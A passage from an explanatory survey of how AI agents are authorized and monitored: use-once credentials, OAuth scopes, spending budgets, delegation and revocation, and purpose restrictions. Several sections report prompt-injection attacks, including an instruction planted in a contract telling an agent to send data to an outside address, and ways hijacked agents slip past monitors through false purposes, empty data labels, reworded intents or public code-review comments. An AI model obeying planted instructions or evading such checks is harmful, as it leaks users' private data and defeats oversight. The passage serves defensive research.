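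budget(*m*), with *p* ≤ *m*, becomes booked(*p*) and budget(*m* − *p*)

Starting from a budget of €1,200, two bookings at €500 leave €200, and no proof exists for a third.

Enforcing this across several servers is difficult because anyone can copy a signed file. A server can confirm that a proof uses the grant once, but it cannot detect whether the agent has sent the same grant to another server. Bowers and colleagues therefore had to decide when a use takes place. If checking a proof consumed the credential, a valid proof would become invalid once it was checked. If searching for a proof consumed it, the client would waste it, because most attempts in a search fail.

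In this design, the use of a use-once credential is recorded after the client finishes the proof and before the server accepts it. Each such credential names a ratifier, an online service that counts its uses. The client sends the finished proof to the ratifier, which records the use and signs an approval valid only for that proof and nonce. The server accepts the credential only with this approval.

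When a proof uses several such credentials, one could be used up even though another is no longer available. For example, someone who buys a cinema ticket should not lose the money if the last seat has gone. The ratifiers therefore run a contract-signing protocol in which either all of them record the use or none does. On desktop computers of the time, each ratifier verified a proof with ten credentials in about 50 milliseconds and its signatures in another 45. Contract signing took longer because the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, but Bowers and colleagues expected a typical proof to need at most two use-once credentials.

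A use-once grant would prevent the repeated hotel bookings in the SPKI example, but it could also leave the user without a room. The user wanted one room, but the ratifier counts uses of a credential. If it records the use and the hotel's system then fails, the grant is gone, and someone has to restore it by means outside the logic. Bowers and colleagues compare this to refunding a ticket when rain stops a baseball game.

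### Whose statements can change the answer

A complicated policy can have consequences that its writers did not foresee, so it helps to know whose statements can affect a given conclusion. Garg and Pfenning proved two noninterference results about this. A statement does not interfere with a conclusion if adding the statement does not change whether the conclusion can be proved.

The simpler result is that, if no rule in the policy applies to principals in general, statements by principals whom neither the policy nor the conclusion mentions make no difference. For principals whom the policy does mention, Garg and Pfenning trace which kinds of statement can lead to which others. In their example, one hospital lets physicians read their patients' records and believes other hospitals about who is whose physician. If another recognized hospital says that Alice is Peter's physician, Alice can read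 Peter's record. If that hospital instead says directly that Alice may read the record, the statement has no effect, because no rule leads from it to the first hospital's decision. A computer can always complete this analysis, but the analysis is conservative and may report an influence that does not exist.

In the Lisbon proof, the tourist board can affect which hotels count as being in Lisbon, but it cannot order a booking, even if it contradicts itself. If it does, the logic implies that the board says every statement, including that every hotel in the world is in Lisbon, but the contradiction alone does not make other principals say the same. The damage is limited to matters on which the user chose to believe the board.

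These results depend on keeping the logic fairly simple. Proofs in Garg and Pfenning's logic need to mention only parts of the premises and the goal, so the analysis can find every way a statement could matter. Garg and Pfenning write that Appel and Felten's higher-order logic lacks this property and is therefore extremely difficult to analyse. They also leave out the unrestricted form of "speaks for", which they consider a security risk because it covers kinds of statement the delegator may not know about.

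Noninterference does not rule out influence through what an AI agent reads. A hotel review site appears in none of the Lisbon premises, so no statement by the site can affect the proof. But text planted on the site can persuade the agent to pick a terrible hotel, and the agent's request is a premise. The logic tracks how one principal's statements affect another's, but not what the agent read before it made the request.

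### Permissions that depend on earlier calls

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for language model agents that builds on use-once credentials. An application declares what the agent may do, and a reference monitor enforces those limits. The monitor's core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. These proofs are about the monitor itself, and the agent does not submit any.

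Each permission has a quota. The monitor counts each call against the first permission on the list that covers it and has quota left. This makes policies hard to change, because widening a permission can block a task that used to be allowed. Suppose the first permission allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A. An agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can instead delete A twice, which the original policy forbade. No other rule for choosing a permission avoids the problem in general. If one permission covers a single deletion of A or B and another covers a single deletion of A or C, the right one to use for A depends on whether B or C comes next, and the monitor has to choose before then.

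Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that some policy changes keep every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. These include raising a quota, adding permissions to the end of the list, and reordering permissions that never cover the same call. For other changes, Lean checks a proposed correspondence between the old and new counters. In a test on 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote, the checks certified all 21 that kept the legitimate tasks working and none of the 30 that broke a task.

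A certified change can still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent may send a public version of a private report to Alice once. Raising the quota to two preserves everything that worked before but also permits a second send.

They also tested two language models under attack on the report task, comparing Agenra with a hand-written guard and with no guard. Without a guard, Qwen sent the raw private report in 15 of 20 trials and Hermes in 1 of 20. With either guard, neither model sent it. The attacks still disrupted the work, and Qwen finished the task in 5 of 20 trials and Hermes in 10 of 20, whether or not there was a guard. In separate trials on GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard. These trials therefore show no advantage over careful hand-written code. Agenra's advantage is that developers can check what a policy change will do.

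The most instructive failure was in the policy; the proofs about the monitor were correct throughout. The original policy required the message to carry a "public" label and go to Alice, but did not require its text to come from the tool that removes private fields. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured during the trials, the monitor admitted five that the hand-written guard refused. Adding a rule about where the text comes from stopped all five. An agent could still run the tool on an attacker's text and send Alice the result, which takes another rule to prevent.

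### A grant for one exact operation

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements, called EBL-Core, for systems that give an agent authority for a single operation. In its worked example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer to Alice of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Software records this request as a structured "intent object". The agent must then propose one fully specified operation, in this case a transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice on a named network with a maximum fee.

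A checker tests the proposal against the intent object and two policies. The root policy sets the basic limits, and an operational policy can add restrictions but cannot remove any. The checker also needs current evidence that Alice is an approved recipient, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. It writes out its reasoning so that a separate verifier can confirm it. If the proposal passes, the system can issue a grant that works once, for that operation only. Changing the recipient to Bob changes the operation's digital fingerprint, so the grant no longer matches.

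Wu and colleagues state six propositions about such a system, including that nobody can use a grant for a different operation through the protected interface and that at most one of several simultaneous attempts to use a grant can succeed. They give short proof sketches rather than computer-checked proofs, and acknowledge that several propositions follow directly from conditions they wrote into the rules. The strongest proposition also assumes that every route to the protected operation requires a grant. Whether that is true depends on how an organization sets up its systems.

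A small Python version of the transfer example gave the expected result for all 34 fixed inputs and all 15 checks of how grants behave over time. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, exactly one attempt succeeded. Another 100 races between using a grant and revoking it all ended properly. These results show that the rules are precise enough to run, but they show little about how well the rules would work in a real payment system, because the same team wrote the program, the verifier and the expected answers.

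For the Lisbon trip, an EBL-Core grant would name Hotel X, the dates and the price. The agent could not switch hotels afterwards. But before the system issued the grant, someone or something would have to decide that Hotel X counts as "somewhere decent to stay".

### What no premise can settle

EBL-Core's guarantees start from the intent object. If software misreads the treasury's message and records the wrong recipient, the system will protect the payment to that recipient from later tampering. Wu and colleagues say the system cannot detect the mistake unless a policy, some evidence or a corrected intent object reveals it.

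Garg and colleagues make a similar remark about course registration. Their rule checks for a free seat, enough credits and an open time slot, but doesn't check whether the student wants to take the course. They left this out because they were modelling only security, and they say a working system must apply the rule only when the student is willing.

Adding the missing condition as a premise, such as "the user meant this grant to cover Hotel X", would require someone to vouch for it. If the user signs it, the server must check another signature, and it is still unclear what the user meant by signing. If a program asserts it, the proof depends on how that program interpreted the user.

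A valid proof establishes that its conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose two users sign the same grant on the same day, under the same policy. One has read it carefully and would accept any Lisbon hotel under €500. The other signed without checking what a program had generated from "somewhere decent to stay", and would refuse Hotel X because it is damp. The premises are identical, so the same proof works for both users, and the booking service cannot tell from the proof which user it is dealing with.

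## How much of a task fits into a permission that agents can pass on?

Few of the services an agent deals with today accept a logical proof. An agent that reads a user's calendar or pays from their account usually presents an access token from OAuth, the standard behind the web pages that ask whether an app may access an account. The user signs in to the service and approves some permissions, and the service gives the app a token, so the app never learns the password. The approved permissions are the token's scope, which *RFC 6749 OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines as a list of strings separated by spaces. The service defines the strings, and each one adds some access.

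### Operators and operations

These strings normally stand for operators, such as "transfer", rather than specific operations. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the agent may have the "transfer" permission, and the user has to agree or give up on the task. The resulting token doesn't limit the amount to $100, the recipient to Bob or the number of transfers to one. When Sharma and colleagues simulated agents that kept the operator but changed the amount or the recipient, every call passed a scope check.

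A bank could define narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500 to Bob", but 20 recipients and 10 spending limits would require 200 scopes for this one operator. And if the user asks the agent to transfer a quarter of their balance at another bank, no scope can specify the amount in advance, because the agent has to look up the balance first. Sharma and colleagues conclude that finer scopes cannot close the gap between the task and the permission. They add that a company's general spending cap doesn't close it either, because an agent asked to pay $100 could pay $499 under a $500 cap.

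### Fixing the details in advance

Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an app include an action's arguments when it asks for permission. In an example from *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), an app requests permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A at a particular account number by sending a structured record of these details. The authorization server uses the record to ask for the user's consent, and the server and the payment service together enforce what the user approved.

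This works well for a single payment whose details the user already knows. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would have to find a hotel before it could fill in the record, then do the same for the flight. Sharma and colleagues point out that each call needs its own approval, and they expect users who get many such requests to turn on automatic approval.

A record can also grant more than it seems to. If it lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data, it allows all four combinations. An app that should only read contacts and write photos has to send two separate records.

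Passing such a permission on is harder than with SPKI, where a server can intersect two tags without knowing what they mean. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to tell whether one record permits more or less than another, because each service defines its own fields. "Write" may include "read" at one service, so that a read token is a narrower version of a write token, while the two may be unrelated at another. An agent therefore can't write a narrower record for a sub-agent and expect every service to recognize it as narrower.

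Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, proposes to solve this with four standard types of constraint, each with its own attenuation rule:

- A delegate may lower a numeric ceiling but not raise it.
- A delegate's time window must lie within the parent's.
- A list of allowed values may lose members, and a list of denied values may gain them.
- A text pattern may match only strings that the parent's pattern matches.

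A list of denied values would let the Lisbon user exclude the hotels by the airport, which SPKI tags cannot do. Madhira also requires each delegate to repeat every constraint it received. In the earlier SPKI example, the agent left out Lisbon, and intersecting the tags restored it. Under Madhira's rules, the service would reject the whole chain, which would expose the mistake but leave the user without a room. The proposal depends on shared names for fields such as price, and nobody has implemented it yet.

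A user's grant can't name arguments that don't exist until the agent acts. For example, a hotel booking returns a reference number, and whoever has the number may be able to change or cancel the stay. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the monitor can allow an operation but quarantine whatever it returns until a separate check authorizes its use.

### $2,000 an order and $50,000 a week

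In an example from Madhira, a company lets an agent place orders of up to $2,000 each, but no more than $50,000 in total within a week. As with the three €500 hotel bookings, a service that checks each request separately can enforce only the first limit. After 25 orders of $2,000 in one week, the service should refuse a 26th that week, even if it is identical to the 25th.

The service therefore needs to keep a running total, like the one used for the Lisbon budget in linear logic. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, adds up the day's spending and blocks any request that would push the total over the daily budget.

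The word "week" needs a definition too. If the total resets every Monday, the agent can spend $50,000 on Sunday and another $50,000 the next morning. If the limit covers any seven days in a row, the service has to keep the date and amount of each recent order. The person who wrote "a week" may not have considered which they meant.

Concurrent requests can cause a different error. Suppose the total stands at $48,500 and two agents each submit a $1,000 order at the same moment. If the service checks both orders before it records either, both pass and the total reaches $50,500. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this problem stale authorization, because the first order makes the approval of the second out of date. The service can avoid it by checking and recording each order in one uninterrupted step.

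A total spending limit is easy to enforce with one service and much harder when the agent orders from several independent suppliers. Madhira describes three arrangements. In the first, the credential names an outside register that every supplier must consult, but an outage at the register stops all orders. In the second, the agent carries a signed voucher showing how much it has spent, and each supplier replaces it with an updated one. Sequence numbers and timestamps make old vouchers hard to reuse, but two suppliers who are not in contact might both accept the same recent one. In the third, the company divides the budget in advance. If ten suppliers each have a $5,000 share, they don't need to contact each other, but the agent cannot spend $7,000 with one supplier even if it has spent nothing elsewhere.

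The same choice arises when an agent delegates part of its budget. *Concordat* (2026), software for running language model agents, subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's so that they can't both spend the same money. An early version let a parent increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. The developers fixed this, but splitting the budget still prevents some good plans. If the Lisbon agent sets aside €700 for flights and €500 for hotels, the hotel agent cannot book a €620 room, even if the flight cost only €300.

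In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), all of an owner's agents draw on one shared budget instead of getting separate allowances. The budget measures risk and refills over time, but a sum of money could work similarly. Sharing avoids unused allowances, but one careless sub-agent can use up what the others need. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, the budget in each token limits only that token, so the surrounding software has to track the total across tokens.

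Agents can together exceed a shared limit even without an attack. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day. On most days they buy at different times and stay well below the company's limit. But a supplier's price alert gives them all a good reason to buy at the same time. If each agent is checked separately, their combined orders exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4, although no agent exceeds its own. Passing every order through a shared ledger keeps the total within the company's limit.

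### A grant that covers data and destinations

None of these limits control where the agent sends the user's passport details. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor that tracks kinds of data and where they may go. A grant has seven parts:

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

Here *h* is the holder, *p* the purpose, *L* a set of labels for the data the holder may handle, *O* a set of operations such as "read" or "transmit", and *S* a set of destinations, which the paper calls sinks. The number *d* limits how many more times the authority may be delegated, and *r* records whether anyone has revoked the grant. (Entries such as "transmit" are operators in the sense used above, since they have no arguments.)

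In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract. The agent reads the contract and delegates the formatting to a worker:

| Part | Main agent's grant | Worker's grant | Attenuation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` | Same text, or the parent's text followed by a slash and more |
| Data labels | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` | Subset of the parent's |
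| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit | Subset of the parent's |
| Destinations | `user.response`, `internal` | `user.response` | Subset of the parent's |
| Depth | *d* | Less than *d* | Strictly smaller |

The monitor creates the worker's grant only if that grant satisfies every rule in the last column and the parent's grant is active and has a depth above zero.

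When an agent wants to do something with data, it proposes an action that states who is acting, for what purpose, with which operation, on data with which labels, and to which destination. The monitor allows it only if all of these hold:

1. The agent is the holder of the grant.
2. The action's purpose is the grant's purpose or extends it after a slash.
3. The operation is in *O*.
4. The action's labels are all in *L*.
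5. The destination is in *S*.
6. Neither this grant nor any grant above it in the chain has been revoked.

Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the contract for the agent to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The worker may follow the instruction, but the monitor blocks the transmission because the address is not among the worker's permitted destinations. The worker also cannot create a sub-agent that is allowed to send data there. If the user cancels the task while the worker is waiting in a queue, revoking the main agent's grant also revokes the worker's.

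For the Lisbon trip, such a grant could allow passport data to go only to the airline. It could not include the €1,200 limit because it cannot express amounts or counts. The prototype also leaves out expiry dates, though Tran-Truong and colleagues say developers could add them.

The monitor only compares the text of purposes, even though the purpose seems to be the part closest to what the user wants. It therefore accepts `contract.summarize/leak` as an extension of `contract.summarize`, just as it accepts `contract.summarize/format`. Whether a logic can express what an action is for is a separate question. In tests where an agent made up a convenient purpose, the monitor still blocked every attack because the limits on labels and destinations still applied.

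### What the monitor stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. In the most realistic test, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. The researchers ran each task with three arrangements of agents and three places for the planted text, once with an attack and once without, for a total of 90 runs.

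Private data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. With the monitor, the agents also completed the work in all 45 unattacked runs. In one email attack, the monitor refused a forbidden transmission, the model proposed it again, and the monitor refused it again.

All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent must post a comment that outsiders can read. Each task had nine attacked runs, so the attacks succeeded every time on code review and never on the other four tasks. The 0.20 rate therefore mostly reflects the share of tasks with a public destination, which was one in five.

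In a separate test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations reduced the leak rate from 0.73 to 0.20, the same reduction as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better when the user had cancelled a task or when an agent sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. It blocked all ten forbidden actions in these situations, while the list allowed them all.

These results assume a good root grant, which trusted software in the prototype creates from a template for each kind of task. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same and changed only this grant. With a minimal grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside web address as a "convenience", 30 succeeded, and the monitor stopped only the 15 that relied on revoked authority. The root grant allowed all 30, so the monitor was working as designed. Leaving a necessary operation out of the grant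 blocked all the legitimate work.

### Why the public comment leaked

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code review leaks affect any monitor that ignores what a message contains and how long it is, so they were not a programming error. Their Proposition 1 covers monitors that decide using only the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. If such a monitor permits a destination that outsiders can read, it will allow an agent to send any secret there.

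The proof is short:

1. Suppose an active chain of grants lets holder *h* use operation *o* to send data with labels *L* to destination *s*, for purpose *p*, and outsiders can read *s*.
2. The monitor then allows some harmless message *m* with these properties.
3. Let *m*′ be a message that contains the secret, and let the agent submit it with the same *h*, *p*, *o*, *L* and *s*.
4. The monitor does not look at the content or length of a message, so it has exactly the same information about *m*′ as about *m*.
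5. It therefore makes the same decision and allows *m*′, and anyone who reads *s* learns the secret.

Step 3 assumes that the agent can submit the secret under the labels *L*. In the intended design, the software that fetches emails or documents attaches the labels, and agents cannot remove them. But in the tests with hostile agents, the monitor relied on the labels the agent declared. An agent could declare none, and the empty set is a subset of every *L*. With reliable labels, the result would apply only to secrets whose labels the grant lets through. That would not have protected the code review task, which involves writing about a vulnerability still under embargo, so the grant has to let the embargo label through to the public comment.

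Removing the destination would prevent such a leak but make the task impossible. The alternative is to check what the message contains. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a monitor that blocked every message containing a marked secret. It stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because a task such as summarizing a confidential contract for its owner requires sending confidential text. They recommend combining the grant with a content check on public destinations only. Someone would still have to decide what a review comment may reveal.

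### Whether the subtask gets the right part

Attenuation ensures that a delegate has no more authority than its parent, but not that it has the authority its subtask needs. If the Lisbon agent may book flights and hotels, it can give the hotel agent permission to book flights only. Attenuation allows this because the permission is a proper subset of the Lisbon agent's authority, even though the hotel agent can now book flights, which it shouldn't, and can't book hotels, which is its job. An agent with ten separate permissions can pass on any of 1,024 subsets under the same rule.

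One response is to limit what a delegate may change. In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a delegated token keeps the parent's action and resource. The number of calls and the lifetime may shrink, and the remaining delegation depth must shrink. Because an agent cannot split a token's action or resource, it cannot pass on the wrong part, but the Lisbon agent would need separate flight and hotel tokens from the start.

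Each token also includes an "intent", such as paying a bill, which the model declares and the monitor checks against a list of permitted intents for that action. A hijacked agent can declare a permitted intent, and Suresh and Gao say the declaration is no evidence of good behaviour. The declaration does stop an agent from reusing the token under a different declared purpose. For sensitive arguments, they rely on a stronger check, which rejects a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read.

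*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system meant to compare the subtask with the original request. At each step, it runs an exact check that authority only narrows. To check intent, it uses a keyword filter and a small language model that estimates whether the subtask's description contradicts the user's request. Training the model on 190 examples of government delegation raised the share of malicious subtasks it detected from 1.7% to 88.3%. The intent check caught only 3 of 23 descriptions that attackers had carefully reworded. Patil argues that no exact check of intent in ordinary language is feasible, but does not claim a formal proof. When the intent check fails, further checks on which calls the agent makes and what kinds of output it produces limit the damage, but the agent may still misuse a permitted call.

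### The same permissions with different futures

Revocation adds a problem that no list of current permissions can solve. Suppose the user authorizes a planning agent, which authorizes a hotel agent. The hotel agent schedules a booking for the evening, and in the afternoon the user revokes the planning agent's authority. Whether the booking should go ahead depends on how the hotel agent got its authority:

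| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | User → planner, planner → hotel agent | User → planner, planner → hotel agent, user → hotel agent |
| Who may book before the revocation | User, planner, hotel agent | User, planner, hotel agent |
| Who may book afterwards | User | User, hotel agent |

In history B, the user's own grant to the hotel agent makes no difference until the planner loses its authority. A system that stores only who may book would treat both histories alike and get one of them wrong. Storing who is connected to whom through a chain of grants would not help, because those connections are also the same in both histories.

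*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. Suppose there is one permission, a root principal and *N* ≥ 2 others, and a principal is authorized when a chain of grants connects it to the root. Then there are at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) histories with identical connections, and for any two of them, some later series of revocations requires different decisions.

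The proof builds them from a single chain:

1. Call the root *v*₀ and let each principal authorize the next, so that *v*₀ → *v*₁ → … → *v*ₙ, where *n* = *N*.
2. Add any selection of shortcuts, which are grants from an earlier principal to one at least two places further on. There are *N*(*N*−1)/2 possible shortcuts, so there are 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) selections.
3. A shortcut connects two principals that the chain already connects, so all of the selections leave the connections unchanged.
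4. Any two different selections disagree about at least one shortcut, say from *vᵢ* to *vⱼ*. Revoke every other grant to *vⱼ* from earlier principals, and then let *vⱼ* try to act.
5. The chain up to *vᵢ* is intact, so *vⱼ* is still authorized if the shortcut exists. If it does not exist, *vⱼ* has lost its authority. The two histories therefore require opposite decisions.

With *N* = 2, the only possible shortcut goes from the root to the last principal. In history B, this shortcut is the user's direct grant to the hotel agent. With ten principals besides the root, there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion histories.

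A system needs only 45 bits to tell those histories apart, so storage is not the difficulty. Choi and colleagues show that the memory needed grows in proportion to *N* without revocation and to *N*² with it. Allowing each principal only one direct grantor would reduce the memory needed, but the hotel agent in history B could then keep only one of its two grants.

Systems that keep the individual grants can make the right decision in both histories. In DelegateGuard, the hotel agent in history B would have two separate capabilities, and revoking the planner's authority would cancel only one of them. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) stores delegations as links in a graph and searches the graph again at every request. It covers six kinds of delegation: full, limited in scope, conditional, limited in depth, limited in time, and dependent on approval by several people.

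In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob can view a folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent may view the folder only while it has an active session in the part of the organization where the folder belongs and a chain of delegations connects it to someone with access, here Bob. When the hour ends or the session leaves that area, the agent loses access without anyone having to revoke a token. But access doesn't depend on Bob's task, so an agent he wanted to read one design document could also read the other documents in that folder. They acknowledge that deciding when one scope is narrower than another still depends on the field of work.

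An agent's own memory is a poor place to keep these records. Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of histories like A and B, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both decisions right. Given a short extract of the events, four open-weight models got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, "allow" or "deny", they got 15 or 16 right, so they could use a correct answer when they had one. Their low scores without it don't establish that they reason badly about delegation, because the extract could leave out the grant that mattered.

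In one test, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when it had the full history and no supplied answers, but none when it had only the short extract. The two extracts in every pair were identical although the correct decisions were opposite, so no model could have been expected to do well with the short extract.

Agents with long tasks often have to summarize past events themselves, and this also caused errors. When two of the open-weight models updated their own length-limited notes as events came in, they got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right. With an exact record of the grants, which fit within the same limit, they got 94 and 88.

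The safest arrangement is to keep the record outside the model and check it before each action. Choi and colleagues compared this with a system that carried out the model's decisions unchecked. In 128 trials of each, the model attempted eight unauthorized actions. All eight took effect in the unchecked system, and none did when a monitor checked them against the record. The model's judgement was equally poor under both systems, and it never got a pair right.

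## Can a logic state what an action is for?

Suppose the Lisbon agent sends a scan of the user's passport to two hotels. The first has to register foreign guests and won't confirm a room without the scan, but the second never asked for it. The two tool calls differ only in the address, and a grant that covers sending passport data to Lisbon hotels permits both. The user would probably object to the second call because it served no purpose for the trip.

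A rule against this has to refer to the purpose of the action. DelegateGuard only compares the text of purposes, so an agent could write "check-in" in both calls. The same problem arose in privacy rules long before AI agents. US health privacy law lets a hospital use a patient's records without the patient's authorization only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. Yahoo promised not to use the content of people's email for marketing. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) sets out to define "only for" and "not for" precisely enough for a computer to check them.

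### Labels and plans

Earlier methods relied on existing purpose labels. Some researchers assigned purposes to job roles, so anyone in a medical role could open records marked for treatment, including a doctor who was just curious about a neighbour. Others labelled sequences of steps or sections of program code, or flagged requests that differed from earlier ones with the same stated purpose. Tschantz and colleagues found that none of these methods offered a way to decide which label was correct. A related project, *Privacy through Accountability*, automatically checks audit logs against the timing rules in privacy law, but leaves the parts about purposes and beliefs to be settled by other means.

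Tschantz and colleagues say that an action is for a purpose if someone chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. This definition handles several cases that simpler ones get wrong. If a physician could reach a diagnosis through either a specialist or an MRI scan, he doesn't need either one, but whichever he chooses is for the diagnosis. A test that finds nothing is still for the diagnosis, but a pointless test isn't, even if the physician ordered it while working toward one.

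In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), the same researchers surveyed how people use the word "purpose". The answers matched the planning account much more closely than the rival view that an action is for any purpose it advances.

### An optimal plan with nothing to spare

The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. It has five parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *t*, *r*, *γ*⟩:

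- *S* is the set of states, such as "X-ray taken, cause unclear".
- *A* is the set of actions, including Stop, which earns nothing and ends the activity.
- *t*(*s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *s*.
- *r*(*s*, *a*) is a number for how well action *a* in state *s* serves the purpose. Each purpose has its own *r*.
- *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts for *γ* times as much.

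A strategy *σ* picks one action for every state. Its value in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow:

*V*(*σ*, *s*) = *r*(*s*, *σ*(*s*)) + *γ* Σ *t*(*s*, *σ*(*s*))(*s*′) · *V*(*σ*, *s*′)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value in any state.

An optimal strategy can still include pointless actions, because actions taken after the last reward don't reduce the total reward. The strategy must therefore also be non-redundant, meaning that no other optimal strategy does the same things but sometimes stops sooner. Behaviour can be for a purpose only if some optimal, non-redundant strategy for that purpose could produce it.

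The 2012 paper reduces this to a test on each action. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the best value anyone can achieve from state *s*, and let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* and then acting as well as possible. The action cannot have been for the purpose if

- *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) < *V*\*(*s*), because another action would have served the purpose better, or
- *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0 and *a* is not Stop, because stopping would have served it at least as well.

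### The physician and the X-ray

In the main example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that he owns, which has a new technique for finding bone damage. He says he did it to reach a diagnosis, but an auditor suspects he did it for the money.

The auditor builds a model in which a diagnosis is worth 12 and everything else is worth 0. The X-ray has a 0.9 probability of being clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. Otherwise the physician must send it to the practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. The paper leaves *γ* open, so this example uses 0.9.

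If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending it away first is worth only 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending a clear X-ray therefore cannot have been for treatment, and the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, which is the best the physician can do, so sending it could have been for treatment, even when the test fails.

The physician could also have sent the X-ray for profit. Tschantz and colleagues consider a second model, in which each sending earns the physician 9 and nothing else counts, and state that the same strategy is optimal for both purposes. This isn't quite right by their own definitions, since a physician who cared only about profit would also send the clear X-rays and wouldn't make a diagnosis afterwards. But the log up to the moment of sending fits both purposes, and a physician who wanted both the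 fee and to keep his job would go on to make the diagnosis.

A single action that no good plan for a purpose would include is enough to rule that purpose out. To confirm a purpose, the auditor would have to exclude every other purpose that could have led to the same behaviour, which Tschantz and colleagues consider practically impossible. They think this limitation matters little under an "only for" rule, because the physician has at least done the right thing, perhaps for the wrong reason. Under a "not for" rule, ruling out profit proves that the physician complied, but failing to rule it out proves neither compliance nor a violation. They suggest that auditors focus on referrals that are consistent with profit but not with treatment.

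A hospital can also avoid the question by banning referrals to a physician's own practice. It would lose some useful referrals, but ordinary access control can enforce the ban because it depends only on the sender and the recipient.

### Two hotels and a passport scan

The same test distinguishes the two hotels. Suppose the purpose is to secure a room, with a reward of 10 when a hotel confirms the booking and *γ* = 0.9. The agent can send the scan, ask for confirmation, or stop. Hotel A ignores requests for confirmation until it has the scan, while Hotel B confirms as soon as the agent asks.

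| Situation | Send the scan | Ask for confirmation | Stop | Could sending be for the room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A, no scan yet | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Hotel B, not confirmed | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 | 0 | No, asking at once is better |
| Hotel B, confirmed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, stopping is just as good |

The user cared about this distinction, and drawing it doesn't require a label from the agent. As with the physician, "yes" means only that the action could have been for the user's purpose. The log would look the same if Hotel A had secretly paid the agent's developer for passport scans.

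The "no" answers are fragile too. Suppose there is a probability *p* that Hotel B cancels a guest's booking if they haven't sent a scan. Asking for confirmation immediately is then worth 10(1 − *p*), and the test rules out sending the scan only if this exceeds 9, which requires *p* to be below 0.1. That threshold is 1 − *γ*, the fraction of value lost to one step's delay. An extra email causes very little delay, so a realistic *γ* would be much closer to 1. If *γ* were 0.999, a one-in-a-thousand risk of cancellation would be enough to make sending the scan count as "for the room".

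The model includes delay but not privacy. One could subtract a penalty *c* whenever a scan leaves the user's computer. With *γ* = 0.9 and *c* = 3, sending the scan to Hotel A is still worth 6, while sending it to Hotel B makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.4. But the user never stated a value for *c*, and few people could. Protecting privacy is also a purpose itself, so adding the penalty makes the reward mix two purposes.

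The facts in the model must also be right. If Hotel B's website wrongly states that all guests must send a scan and an agent believes it, the agent will send one. An auditor who knows the hotel's real policy will then flag the agent. Tschantz and colleagues expect similar false alarms about people who plan honestly but badly.

Running these calculations before every email would be impractical, so the 2012 paper suggests running them in advance on simulated cases and turning the results into a simple rule. For example, if physicians share a regional store of medical records, the rule might let them read a stranger's record only if they are very likely to treat that person. For the Lisbon trip, the rule might be "send the scan only to hotels on the list of those that require it". A monitor can check that rule without analyzing the agent's purpose.

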